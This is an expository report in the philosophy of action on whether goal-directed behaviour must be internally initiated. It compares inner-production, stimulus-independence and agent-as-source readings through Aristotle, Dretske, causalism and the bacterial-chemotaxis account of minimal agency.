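# Does goal-directed action have to start from within the agent?

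## What the question is and what "internally initiated" can mean

An agent, in the broadest sense, is a being that can act, and the philosophy of action asks what acting consists in. In his 1978 paper *The Problem of Action*, Harry Frankfurt described the task as explaining the contrast between what an agent does and what merely happens to him. One old answer is that what an agent does starts within the agent, while what happens to it starts somewhere else. Aristotle used this answer in the *Nicomachean Ethics* to tell voluntary acts from involuntary ones. Neuroscientists rely on a version of it when they design experiments on voluntary movement, and some theorists of biology use another when they ask whether a bacterium is an agent. The versions differ a good deal, and some philosophers think that where a behaviour begins is not what makes it an action.

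Four cases illustrate the question. A strong wind pushes a cyclist across a square until a bicycle rack stops her; on a calmer day, she walks to the same rack and reaches for her bicycle. A doctor taps a patient just below the kneecap and the leg kicks. A driver at a junction pulls away when the light turns green. A volunteer in a laboratory presses a button whenever she likes.

### Starting and directing

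For each of these, one can ask what set the movement off at that moment and what, if anything, directs it towards an outcome. The two answers may differ.

When the wind blows a cyclist into a bicycle rack, it both starts her movement and determines where she ends up. She would miss the rack if it had been moved a few metres. By contrast, when she reaches for her bicycle, her hand will follow if the bicycle moves. In a knee-jerk reflex, the doctor's tap clearly starts the kick, but the patient isn't trying to bring anything about, and the leg would swing the same way if the doctor's shin were in front of it.

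The light determines when the driver starts, but he directs the action himself. He crosses the junction because he is on his way home, and he will brake if a pedestrian steps out. The woman with the button is nearly his opposite, since nothing outside her determines when she presses it, but the press serves little purpose. In *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, a review of philosophical and neuroscientific work on intentional action, Bonicalzi and Haggard (2019) report a standing complaint that participants in such experiments repeat a meaningless movement and have no reason to make it at one moment rather than another. They reply that much of ordinary life is like that, and that someone who crosses the street now rather than a little later, for no particular reason, still crosses it voluntarily.

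So a theory that defines goal-directed behaviour by how it starts makes a substantive claim. Perhaps everything with a goal does start in the required way, but the idea of a goal does not guarantee it.

### Three readings

The phrase "internally initiated" brings a difficulty of its own, because writers use it for at least three different requirements.

Inner production is the weakest sense of "internally initiated". It requires only that the immediate cause of the movement lie inside the agent. This excludes movements caused directly by outside forces, such as the wind, but little else. Even the knee jerk qualifies, because the tap only stretches a tendon, and the patient's own thigh muscle lifts the leg by contracting on a signal from the spinal cord.

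Stimulus-independence, or spontaneity, is stronger. It requires that no outside event trigger the behaviour at that moment. Bonicalzi and Haggard describe this as the usual working definition in cognitive neuroscience, and it is well suited to laboratory experiments. In one condition, participants press a button whenever they see a red dot. In the other, they make a similar movement but choose when to make it, which movement to make, or whether to move at all. Researchers then compare brain activity in the two conditions. Bonicalzi and Haggard see the definition as limited, however, because it only states what a voluntary action lacks. Borrowing terms from Isaiah Berlin, they call it a "freedom from" account and ask for a "freedom to" account to go with it.

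On the agent-as-source reading, an action can have an outside trigger, but the agent's own goals or organisation must determine whether and how it acts more than its surroundings do. A green light, for example, prompts a driver to move only if she wants to go somewhere, so a driver waiting for her passenger to get back in will stay put. The entry on action in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes such behaviour from reflexes in a similar way. In a reflex, the stimulus is both necessary and sufficient for the response, while many responses to cues occur only if the agent already has certain intentions. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) formalises a related idea, that an external trigger alone does not determine when an act begins because the outcome also depends on dynamics specific to the agent, at a level of description coarser than that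 of its parts. *Two Distinctions That Help to Chart the Interplay Between Conscious and Unconscious Volition* (2019) gives a more demanding variant, which reserves "self-initiated" for actions that follow from conscious deliberation or integration but still allows some direct external triggers.

The readings sort the cases as follows.

| Case | Inner production | Stimulus-independence | Agent as source |
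|---|---|---|---|
| The wind carries the cyclist to the rack | No | No | No |
| The cyclist reaches for her bicycle | Yes | Yes, if nothing prompted her just then | Yes |
| The knee jerk | Yes | No | No, on most accounts |
| The driver pulls away at green | Yes | No | Yes |
| The volunteer presses at will | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The wind example does not count as internally initiated on any reading, so it is a poor argument for any one of them. The readings give different results for the knee jerk and the driver. The second row is also odd, because if a friend had called out "mind your bike!" a second earlier, the cyclist's reach would no longer be stimulus-independent, even though she would be reaching for the same thing and correcting her hand in the same way. The last row is marked "probably" because the volunteer chooses when to press the button, but she is pressing it at all only because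 the experimenter asked her to.

All three readings also assume that one can say where the agent ends. Samengo (2017) questions this assumption in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*. Goal-directed behaviour takes many possible starting states to the same end, as when a footballer gets the ball into the net from anywhere on the pitch. Samengo argues that this requires information about the starting state to pass to something outside the agent. Whether a physical system displays goal-directed behaviour then depends on where an observer draws the agent's border, and a cause that is inside one border may be outside another.

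### Goal-directed, voluntary, intentional

Whether action must start within the agent also depends on what that requirement is meant to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* distinguishes the activity of a fire that burns a log, the acts of ants that build a nest or a cat that stalks a bird, and the things people do intentionally, like phoning a friend or knitting a sweater. The meaning of "what makes something an action?" depends on which of these we are contrasting. This report uses three terms to keep the contrasts apart.

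Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that occurs, and that the agent adjusts, because it tends to bring about a certain outcome. Accounts differ on what this "because" requires. In *Solution to the Problem of Action*, a page of his lecture notes on behavioural science, Stephen Butterfill says that an action is directed to an outcome, its goal, when it happens in order to bring that outcome about. A goal in this sense might be a full glass or an open door. He uses "goal-state" for the intention or other state that links the agent's action to the goal. Neither his definition nor the first one mentions what starts the behaviour. Many psychologists use "goal" differently. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, draws on a definition of goals as "internal representations of desired states", which places goals inside the agent. But behaviour guided by such a representation can still be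 started by something outside the agent, as when a driver who has home in mind the whole time he waits at a red light moves off because the light changes.

Voluntary action is harder to define because authors disagree about whether it requires conscious control. Bonicalzi and Haggard define voluntary actions as guided movements, as opposed to reflexes and spasms, and include absent-minded ones such as scratching oneself or pacing about a room. *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* (2025) ties the term to conscious control over whether, when and how one acts, which would seem to exclude an absent-minded scratch. The broader definition is more convenient for comparing people with other animals.

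Intentional action is what an agent does on purpose, and on most accounts it is a narrower class than goal-directed behaviour. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, whose work from the late 1950s and early 1960s still frames the debate, both held that to act intentionally is to act for a reason. A cat that pounces on a mouse or an infant who reaches for a toy behaves purposefully but does not clearly act for a reason. Anscombe and Davidson also held that an action is intentional only under a description. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, someone turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. On their view only one event takes place here. It is intentional if we describe it as turning on the light, but not if we describe it as warning a burglar. Because the event has only one beginning, the fact that it began inside the agent cannot determine which of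 its descriptions are the intentional ones.

The versions of the requirement correspond to these different terms. Inner production, in its plain form, distinguishes behaviour from merely being moved. Davidson's followers narrow the inner cause to an intention, or to a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it, and use this narrower version to define intentional action. Neuroscientists use stimulus-independence to define voluntary action. The agent-as-source reading is usually meant to define agency itself, though some authors also apply it to goal-directedness. *A Matter of Time* (2026), for example, holds that a living thing's basic goal is to go on existing, that its own organisation generates this goal, and that a target assigned to a machine by its designer does not meet this standard.

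According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is wide agreement that agency involves initiation by the agent, but much less on what initiation is. Some philosophers identify it with causation by the agent's desires, beliefs or intentions. Others hold that an agent can start an action for no reason and without any prior intention, and that this power does not reduce to anything simpler. Their notion of spontaneity is stronger than the neuroscientists', because it makes the action independent of the agent's own motives as well as of outside cues.

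### Aristotle on origins

Book III of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, from about 350 BC, gives the classic statement of the requirement. Aristotle wants to know which acts deserve praise or blame and which deserve pardon, and he begins with compulsion. An act is compulsory when its "moving principle is outside" and the person contributes nothing to it, as when a wind carries a man somewhere, or when men who have him in their power do. W. D. Ross's translation refers to the "principle" that moves the parts of the body, but another translation of *Book 3* uses "starting-point", which makes it clearer that Aristotle means where the movement begins.

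Aristotle then considers people who throw their cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody throws goods away for its own sake, but any sensible man will do it to save himself and his crew. Aristotle calls such actions mixed, but more like voluntary ones, because they are worth choosing at the time of acting, which is the time that counts, and because the principle that moves the man's limbs is in him, so it is in his power to act or not. He discusses this case alongside that of a man who does something base because a tyrant holds his parents and children.

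In Aristotle's example, the storm gives the sailor his reason to jettison the cargo, but the origin of the movement is in the sailor, and Aristotle does not qualify this. Bonicalzi and Haggard find in the passage a hint that agency comes in degrees, but they contradict the text when they describe the origin as external, namely the need to lighten the boat. The action is mixed only with respect to choice. No one would choose to lose a cargo in the abstract, though a sensible person would choose it in that storm.

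Another of Aristotle's arguments in the same chapter bears on stimulus-independence. He denies that pleasant and noble objects compel people from outside. If they did, he argues, every act would be compulsory, since people do everything for the sake of such objects. He also finds it absurd to hold the objects responsible rather than oneself for being "easily caught" by them. On his view, an action can be prompted by something outside the agent, such as an attractive object or presumably a traffic light, and still originate within the agent.

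Voluntary action requires knowledge as well as an inner origin. The agent must know the particular circumstances, such as what he is doing, to whom and with what, so a man who lets off a catapult when he only meant to show how it works does not fire it voluntarily. The origin can also lie well before the deed. A man who has thrown a stone cannot get it back, but it was in his power to throw it. Lawmakers double the penalty for drunken offenders because the offender could have stayed sober.

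The agent-as-source reading fits Aristotle best of the three, although his wording sounds like inner production. He moves directly from "the origin is in the man" to "it is in his power to do it or not". If "in the man" meant only that the immediate cause is inside his body, the knee jerk would be a counterexample, because its immediate cause is inside the patient's body and yet he cannot hold it back.

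### What counts as an agent

Aristotle allowed that children and animals act voluntarily but denied that they choose, since choice in his sense involves deliberation. Later philosophers have often been stricter. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have the beliefs and desires that intentional action requires. Pacherie (2026) says in *Agency* that philosophers who take human intentional action as their model find it hard to give a positive account of anything simpler.

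For very simple organisms, what counts as internally initiated depends largely on which reading we choose. A bacterium that changes course as nearby nutrients thin out is responding to its surroundings almost all the time, so almost nothing it does would count under stimulus-independence. Its behaviour would easily count under inner production, but so would every reflex. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed a definition in 2009 that falls between the two. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, an agent is a unified thing, distinct from its environment, that does something by itself in accord with a goal or norm. "By itself" means that it regulates its own exchange with the environment. Bacteria qualify as agents under this definition because it doesn't require them to represent a goal.

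Barandiaran and colleagues also require a metabolism that maintains the agent, which rules out machines. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that AI systems can represent goals and reason about them, but that their goal-directedness is extrinsic because it comes from their designers. This objection concerns the source of the goals, while the objection that a machine waits for someone to prompt it concerns what triggers its actions, and either could apply to a system without the other. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), a critique of methods for measuring goals in AI systems, instead proposes that goals need not be intrinsic properties of agents and may emerge from their interaction with the environment. The dispute matters in practice because developers increasingly rely on systems that can act on the world and on other agents, which, according to *Agency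 in Humans and AI* (2026), brings great promise and distinctive risks.

There are four positions on whether an action must start within the agent. Some philosophers hold that a movement counts as something the agent does only if its cause lies inside the agent. Others hold that an inner cause is not enough, and that the agent itself must be the source of what it does. Frankfurt and his followers hold that what matters is whether the agent guides the behaviour while it is under way, whatever started it. Others, including Bonicalzi and Haggard, hold that internal initiation is a matter of degree, with a driver responding to a green light falling between a reflex and a wholly self-paced act.

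## The view that the movement must have its cause inside the agent

The weakest reading of "internally initiated", inner production, requires the immediate cause of a movement to lie inside the agent. The American philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of behaviour on this idea in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He wanted to show what a person's reasons could explain if nerves and muscles fully explain why her body moves. He starts by defining behaviour.

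### Behaviour as a process

When a rat presses a lever, its paw goes down. If an experimenter pushes the lever with the rat's paw, the paw goes down too, perhaps along the same path, but the rat hasn't pressed the lever. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain that for Dretske the difference is that the movement is caused by some event or process inside the rat when the rat presses the lever, and by something outside it when the experimenter moves its paw.

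Dretske holds that behaviour is the process in which an inner cause, C, produces a movement, M, so the rat's behaviour is not the movement of its paw. When a man wiggles his ears, for instance, Dretske describes his wiggling them as "C's causing M", "a process of which M is the product". The process can continue beyond the body. On Ludwig's (1993) reading in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, lifting a cup begins with C causing the arm to move and continues until the cup rises.

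This gives reasons something of their own to explain. A physiologist can explain why my arm rose by tracing the signals that made the muscles contract. Explaining why I raised my arm means explaining why a process of this kind took place in me, and Dretske thinks reasons do this. However good biologists become at explaining how his limbs move, he writes, "I remain the expert on what makes me move the way I do".

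The definition is deliberately broad. Snoring, blinking and breathing count as behaviour because their causes lie inside the body. Blinking is still your behaviour even if someone triggers it by jabbing a hand towards your face. Dretske reserves "action" for behaviour in which the internal cause, C, consists of the agent's reasons, such as a belief and a desire.

In Lockery and Stich's wording, the inner event need only be a salient part of the cause. Some such qualification is necessary, since the hand helps to cause the blink. But what is salient depends partly on what one wants to know. A doctor testing reflexes might well name the tap of her hammer as the cause of the kick.

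### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske's other main idea is a distinction between two kinds of cause, which Ludwig explains with the thermostat in his house. It turns on the heater when the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit (20 degrees Celsius). In a common type of thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as the room cools, and at the set temperature it closes an electrical circuit that turns on the heater. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause, the event that sets the process off.

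None of this explains why the thermostat turns on the heater and not the washing machine. It does so because someone ran a wire from the thermostat to the heater. That person's work is the structuring cause, because it made a drop in temperature have this effect. Lockery and Stich imagine a thermostat that opens a garage door on warm days. A visitor could trace every step from the warm air to the door's motor and still not know why anyone had connected the thermostat to the door. The owner may have done it to cool the house, to let the dog out, or as a joke.

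Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, defines structuring causes as "events that cause a triggering cause to produce its effect". Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the reason moving the mouse has that effect. Whether a cause is structuring or triggering depends on which effect is being explained. As Ludwig points out, a structuring cause of one thing is also a triggering cause of something else. For example, an electrician's work is the structuring cause of a heater's coming on tonight, but it was the triggering cause of the connection between the thermostat and the heater.

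Learning can form connections in an animal like those an electrician wires into a machine. Suppose an experimenter puts an untrained rat in a box with a lamp and a lever that delivers food only while the lamp is on.

1. From the start, some state of the rat's brain occurs when the lamp is on. Dretske says that this state indicates the light, much as a wide ring in a tree trunk indicates a year of strong growth. It does not yet make the rat press the lever.
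2. Sooner or later, the rat happens to press the lever while the lamp is on, and food arrives.
3. With repetition, the brain state comes to cause lever presses. It gains this control because it indicates the light. If food had not depended on the lamp, the state would not have become linked to the paw.
4. The state now has the function of indicating the light. Dretske therefore says that it represents the light, and he counts it as a simple belief.

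From then on, the lamp triggers each press, and the rat's training explains why the lamp has that effect. Dretske similarly treats a desire for food as the tendency for such links to form when a movement brings food.

Lockery and Stich compared this sketch with the neurobiology of the 1980s and found that it fit quite well. Neurobiologists had long known of brain states that vary with particular stimuli, and of places in the brain and spinal cord where artificial stimulation produces a twitch or a blink. But most of what they knew about how the two become linked came from Pavlovian conditioning, in which the reward does not depend on what the animal does. They knew much less about how animals learn from the results of their own movements, the kind of learning Dretske's theory relies on.

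### Outside triggers

The distinction allows behaviour to be produced within the agent and still depend on an outside stimulus. The lamp sets off the trained rat's lever press, so the press is not spontaneous, but it is still the rat's behaviour because a state inside the rat produces it. What the rat has learned also explains why the lamp leads to a lever press rather than to nothing.

*Two Distinctions*, the 2019 article in *Frontiers in Psychology* that reserves "self-initiated" for the results of conscious deliberation or integration, applies the same idea to people. Suppose a driver gets an expensive traffic fine and resolves to brake at yellow lights. Some weeks later a light turns yellow, and she brakes before she has thought about it. The light is the triggering cause. Her decision is the structuring cause, because its direct effect was to give her a disposition to brake when she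 sees yellow. *Two Distinctions* calls it extremely unlikely that an unbroken chain of neural events, each triggering the next, leads from the decision to the braking. If she made the decision through conscious deliberation, her braking can be consciously self-initiated, even though it is an automatic response to an outside event.

The article extends this analysis to volunteers who lift a finger whenever they like, as in Benjamin Libet's experiments on conscious intention. On this view, a volunteer makes the decision that matters when she agrees to follow the instructions. That decision disposes her to respond to an inner trigger, which might be a random fluctuation in brain activity. As with the driver, an earlier decision explains what she does now, and the main difference is that her trigger is internal while the driver's is external.

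However, a structuring cause is not necessarily the agent's own. A drill sergeant who trains recruits to drop to the ground at a whistle also gives them a disposition, one they may never have decided to have. In the rat's case, the experimenter chose to make food depend on the lamp. The 2019 article treats coercion and manipulation as outside influences that undermine self-initiation, but leaves open exactly which influences do so. Any learning or decision also has earlier causes, many of them outside the agent.

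### Reasons and intentions as inner causes

The causal theory of action narrows the inner cause to the agent's reason for acting, understood as a desire together with a belief. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Donald Davidson argued that a reason explains an action only if the reason causes the action. Suppose Fred walks into the kitchen. He wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge, and he also wants to check the oven. Either reason would make sense of what he does, but perhaps he goes only for the beer. Davidson would say that this is true because Fred's desire for beer and his belief about the fridge caused him to go, and his wish to check the oven did not.

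Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, calls the general view causalism and defines it as the thesis that explanations of intentional action are both causal and teleological. Such explanations give the cause of an action by citing the goal or reason behind it. According to Kim (1991), in *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior*, Dretske starts from the same thesis as Davidson, then adds that what a belief is about helps explain why it causes one movement rather than another.

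On the causal theory, an arm that rises in a spasm has the wrong kind of inner cause, because no belief, desire or intention produced the movement. In a deviant causal chain, an intention does cause the intended outcome, but the agent has no control over how. Causalists therefore also have to explain how a reason must cause a movement for the movement to count as an action.

Absent-minded behaviour raises a different problem. A man puzzling over a question gets up and paces about the room. He didn't decide to pace, and he may not notice that he is doing it until he has crossed the room several times. His pacing seems to be something he does, perhaps even intentionally, but it is not obvious which belief and desire caused it. A causalist can insist that the man had a desire he failed to notice, but without other evidence this looks like an invention to save the theory.

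John Searle accounted for unplanned actions in *Intentionality* (1983) by distinguishing two kinds of intention. A prior intention is formed before acting, such as a plan to phone a friend this evening. An intention in action is part of the action itself and causes the bodily movement. Searle held that every intentional action involves an intention in action, but that many have no prior intention. A man who paces about the room without having planned to lacks only the prior intention, so his movements still have the inner cause that this view requires.

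The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie divides intentions into three levels. A distal intention, such as a commuter's intention to take the six o'clock train, concerns the future. When the time comes, it gives rise to a proximal intention to leave now, fitted to her situation. The proximal intention gives rise to motor intentions, which specify how her legs and hands should move. Someone who paces absent-mindedly has no distal intention to pace, but motor intentions can still shape each step.

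These distinctions preserve the inner cause, but they change what it explains. Evidence of a prior intention can appear well before the action, as when the commuter tells a colleague at noon which train she will take. Evidence of an intention in action usually comes from the action itself. The man's turning at the wall and stepping around the chair is good evidence that something in him controls his steps, but much weaker evidence that an inner event with a suitable content started them.

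### Inner causes without goals

An inner cause is not enough to make behaviour goal-directed, since knee jerks and snores have inner causes too. A thermostat's behaviour also has an inner cause, its bent metal strip, though it at least tends to bring about a certain outcome. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett uses the thermostat to illustrate the basic structure of explanation by belief and desire. In his description, which puts the mental verbs in quotation marks, the thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing the switch will make it so, and closes the switch.

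Dretske excludes such cases by requiring learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, states the account as three conditions an output must meet to be an action.

1. The system has inner states of some type that correlate with a feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce that type of output when it is in those states.
3. It learns this partly because the states correlate with that feature.

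A bird that learns to eat red pellets satisfies all three. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and the bird learns to peck in that state because the pellets taste good. The thermostat does not satisfy all three, because a manufacturer built in its response. Dretske also discusses the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. The plant must have some inner state that correlates with the season and causes the change, but evolution set up this connection and the plant did not learn it.

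Daniel Dennett questioned why learning should matter. If evolution or a designer can connect an inner state to a useful response because of what the state indicates, it seems arbitrary to count only connections that the individual has learned. Butlin notes that without the learning requirement, plants and simple artefacts would be agents, but he finds this answer unsatisfying because it shows that Dretske needs the requirement without showing why it is true. A better answer might be that an agent must have some independence from the information that shaped its initial form. A trained rat has this independence, since its response to the lamp comes from its own history rather than from its species' or a designer's. Butlin thinks a full justification would need more, but he grants Dretske the requirement for the sake of argument.

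His own objection is that learning isn't enough. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by adjusting itself whenever it received the correct label. During training, certain patterns of activity inside it came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation they came to cause the output "panda". AlexNet therefore satisfies all three conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue any goal. It learns only which output is correct for each picture, and its outputs don't affect which picture comes next.

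Butlin proposes to add that an agent must be capable of instrumental behaviour, meaning that it can produce outputs because they contribute to later success. For example, a system that learns a video game from its score may learn to make a move that earns nothing now because it leads to a position from which the system can score. The addition has more to do with goals than with where action starts, since both systems respond to inputs and produce their outputs from within.

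*Content, intention, and explanation* raises a related worry. It argues that even if Dretske's theory can account for individual pieces of behaviour, it is inadequate for coordinated sequences. Some steps in a sequence contribute to a goal, while others make sense only on the assumption that the agent will reach it. Someone going to Lisbon in June buys a plane ticket to get there, and asks a neighbour to water her plants because she will be away. Listing an inner cause for each step would not explain why the steps belong together.

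### Whether content does any work

Dretske's critics also dispute whether a belief's content, or what it is about, can structure behaviour. Ludwig argues that on Dretske's account the content arises too late to do this. The rat's brain state represents the light only once it has come to cause lever presses, so its content cannot explain why the link between the state and the movement formed. The link formed because the state indicated the light during training, before it represented the light.

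Dretske replied to this objection when Ludwig presented an earlier version of the paper in 1991. He said that content is relevant to the explanation because it is a pointer to the facts that did the structuring. Saying that the rat believes the light is on would then be a short way of referring to its history with the lamp. Ludwig found this implausible and asked why, if content is only a pointer, we don't simply cite the earlier facts. Dretske's reply helps explain why talk of beliefs is useful, but he also seems to concede that the history, rather than the content, is the cause.

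Dretske could instead identify content with past indication itself. Content would then exist early enough, but almost everything would have it, because anything that has existed for a while has indicated something. In his 2004 paper, he still maintains the general claim that representational facts can be structuring causes of behaviour, even though biological events trigger it.

The timing objection is weaker in the case of the driver who resolved to brake at yellow lights. Her decision was already about yellow lights when it gave her the disposition to brake at them, so its content did not depend on the link it set up. A full theory would still have to explain how her decision got that content, but the claim that earlier decisions can structure later behaviour does not depend on Dretske's account of how beliefs get their content.

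Ludwig also objects that Dretske's account cannot explain how flexibly people act on their beliefs. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may insult you back, hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. Dretske ties the content of a belief to the movement it came to cause during learning, which leaves most of these responses unexplained. The account could instead give the belief a role in combination with other states, but simple reinforcement, which explains how one brain state comes to cause one movement, would not explain how the belief acquired that role. Lockery and Stich reach the compatible conclusion that Dretske has found a notion of representation that is useful in animal psychology but is a poor model of human thought.

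Finally, Ludwig asks us to imagine a person who has existed for five minutes. We would happily explain what he does by citing his reasons, although he has no history of learning for them to refer to. A defender of Dretske can reply that a being with no history has no beliefs, even if he seems to. Ludwig thinks that our being able to imagine the case so easily is evidence against this reply, but he does not rest his argument on it. That is probably wise, since being able to imagine such a person tells us little about whether he would have beliefs.

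These objections challenge the attempt to explain an agent's reason as an inner cause, but none of them shows that behaviour can occur without an inner cause. Even if that attempt succeeds, the belief or intention that causes a movement is only part of the agent. *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, a dissertation on the causal theory, asks how a movement caused by such a part can count as something the whole agent actively does. It answers that the parts of an agent have functions that depend on the agent's ends, and that a movement is the agent's own if the part that causes it has the function of producing behaviour that serves those ends. This would exclude a muscle cramp, but the knee jerk is less clear, because the reflex behind it helps people stay upright.

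## The view that the agent itself must be the source of the action

When a person with Parkinson's disease has a tremor, her own nervous system causes it, so the movement meets the requirement that it be produced from within. Yet few people would say that she is shaking her hand. One response, the agent-as-source reading, requires that the agent as a whole, and not just an isolated mechanism inside it, settle whether and how it acts.

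### Three conditions

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde give a biological version of this view in *Defining Agency* (2009). They hold that a system is an agent if it meets three conditions, which they get by breaking down the idea of a system that does something by itself according to a norm.

To be an individual, a system must mark itself off from its surroundings. An office worker may treat her desk, lamp and computer as one system, her workplace, but they form one only because of how she uses them. A living cell, by contrast, marks itself off through its own chemical reactions, which build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the reactions going by holding their ingredients in place.

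Interactional asymmetry requires the agent, more than its environment, to regulate the exchange between the two. Normativity requires this regulation to succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system's own organisation, as a cell's regulation fails if it doesn't keep the cell alive. A planet's motion is not normative in this sense because the planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity.

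Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases.

| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gas in a container | No | No | No |
| A cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the result benefits the cell |
| A person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| A kitten that its mother warms | Yes | No | Yes |
| A bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

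The asymmetry condition, which requires the agent itself to be the source of the action, is needed to exclude cases such as a kitten that gets warmer because its mother has moved closer. The kitten is an individual, and warmth is good for it by a standard that its own body sets, so without this condition we would have to say that the kitten is warming itself. The condition also excludes a patient on an operating table, since the surgeon does the work that benefits the patient.

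The tremor fits less well, because one could say that it already fails the asymmetry condition, without appealing to norms. Barandiaran and colleagues also say that an agent acts as a whole and that no module inside it drives it to act. A tremor seems to be driven in that way, since a local fault in the nervous system produces it whatever the rest of the person is doing.

The definition requires a network of processes that depend on one another and would run down in isolation. It does not require metabolism, although its clearest examples are living things and summaries of it can suggest that it does. Chemical reactions form such a network in a cell, and Barandiaran and colleagues think that patterns of brain activity or a person's habits could form one too. They rule out systems that only satisfy norms imposed from outside, such as a program that optimises a function its designer has fixed.

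### How to detect the asymmetry

The side that supplies the energy for an exchange is not always the side that regulates it. A bacterium uses its own fuel when it pumps ions out through its membrane and none when it drifts in a current, so its energy use shows when it is in control. But the wind does nearly all the work of carrying a gliding bird, and the bird still controls its flight with slight movements of its wings.

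Another way to tell whether the agent is the source of an action is to check statistically whether changes in the agent tend to come before changes in its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues object that someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it differ physically for only a split second. After that, gravity and the air dominate both descents. Without a large sample of nearly identical dives and falls, a statistical test would probably not detect the difference.

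They therefore settle for something weaker than causation, which they call modulation, and express it in three equations.

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent and E is the state of its environment. In the first two equations, each changes in a way that depends on both, so neither has priority. Q is the set of conditions under which they interact, such as the solid ground under the diver's feet. The third equation introduces the asymmetry. For a limited time, T, the agent's own state changes some of these conditions, p, in a way that the environment typically does not. When the diver pushes off, her muscles change her condition from standing on rock to free fall. The same push a few metres back from the edge would only have moved her forward a little.

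An agent in this sense doesn't have to start every exchange or control it continuously. In an extreme case, it only needs to be able to stop one. This requirement is quite different from stimulus-independence, since an agent may modulate an exchange in response to something that has just happened outside the agent.

### A bacterium climbing a sugar gradient

Barandiaran and colleagues' main example of a minimal agent is a bacterium that swims towards food, a behaviour called chemotaxis. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims with several long filaments called flagella, each turned by a rotary motor at its base. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the flagella form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight run for about a second. When some of the motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second. It then sets off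 in a roughly random direction.

The cell does not turn towards the sugar. It only changes how often it tumbles.

1. Receptors in the cell's membrane respond to sugar outside. When a run takes the cell into a higher concentration, the receptors make an enzyme called CheA less active.
2. CheA normally activates a small protein, CheY, which makes the motors switch to clockwise. With less active CheY, the cell tumbles less often and the run goes on for longer.
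3. Over the following seconds, other enzymes readjust the receptors until CheA returns to its usual level of activity, even if the sugar stays plentiful. The cell therefore responds to rises and falls in concentration and not to the absolute level.
4. Runs that happen to lead towards more sugar last longer than other runs, so over many runs the cell drifts up the gradient.

Barandiaran and colleagues point out that only an observer can see the gradient as a shape in space. The cell receives a single quantity that rises and falls as it swims.

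Barandiaran and colleagues locate the source of this behaviour in the way *E. coli* changes its rate of tumbling. The cell tumbles even in a perfectly uniform liquid, so it often changes course without any outside event to prompt it, but random tumbles alone would not take it to food. By changing its rate of tumbling, the cell alters its exchange with its surroundings in a way that helps to keep it alive. The same organisation that needs the sugar also regulates the search for it. A rival reading of the same facts is that the gradient steers the cell from outside.

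Whether the cell itself is the source of its swimming depends largely on how closely the swimming is tied to the rest of the cell. The table in *Defining Agency* specifies "metabolic-dependent chemotaxis" rather than just chemotaxis. If the receptors and motors worked the same way whether the cell was starving or well fed, they would still bring it to food, but they would work much like a reflex. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open what to say about useful behaviour produced by a mechanism that works independently of the rest of the organism.

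*Naturalising Agent Causation* (Potter and Mitchell, 2022) gives some evidence that a cell's response to a stimulus also depends on the cell's internal state. Biologists often present chemotaxis as a simple chain from receptor to flagellum, but Potter and Mitchell argue that it looks so simple partly because experimenters hold the cell's metabolic state constant. That state continually modulates the chain, so the same stimulus can have different effects. Bacteria also combine information about acidity, temperature and the concentration of dissolved substances. In *E. coli*, a signalling pathway that responds to heat can modulate one involved in respiration.

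This shows that the chain from receptor to flagellum is not the full cause of what the cell does. Potter and Mitchell go further and conclude that the whole cell is the cause. However, a longer list of interacting parts might explain the behaviour equally well. A car's acceleration depends on its engine temperature and fuel quality as well as on the pedal, but this does not make the car the source of its own acceleration.

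The equations run into difficulty here too. We might treat the bacterium's rate of tumbling as the condition p that the cell modulates. But we could also treat it as another variable in the cell's state, S, and then the equations would describe two coupled systems with no asymmetry. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as modulating a condition is often the modeller's choice, and they would like a more principled account.

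### Agents that settle what happens

Some philosophers reach a similar requirement by objecting that the causal theory of action reduces a person to the place where causes and effects occur. *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* calls this the problem of disappearing agents. It quotes Richard Taylor, who argued in 1966 that he is not identical with any event or state inside him, so if he himself causes something, no such event can be its real cause.

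A committed causal theorist will find it confused to ask where the agent is in her account. On her view, acting just is having one's beliefs and desires cause one's movements in the right way, so the question is like asking how a heart attack can be a heart that stops beating. The dissertation replies that doctors could identify heart attacks with stopped hearts only because this fitted what people already knew about heart attacks, such as the chest pain. We also know some things about action, for instance that agents control what they do, so it is fair to ask whether the causal theory fits them.

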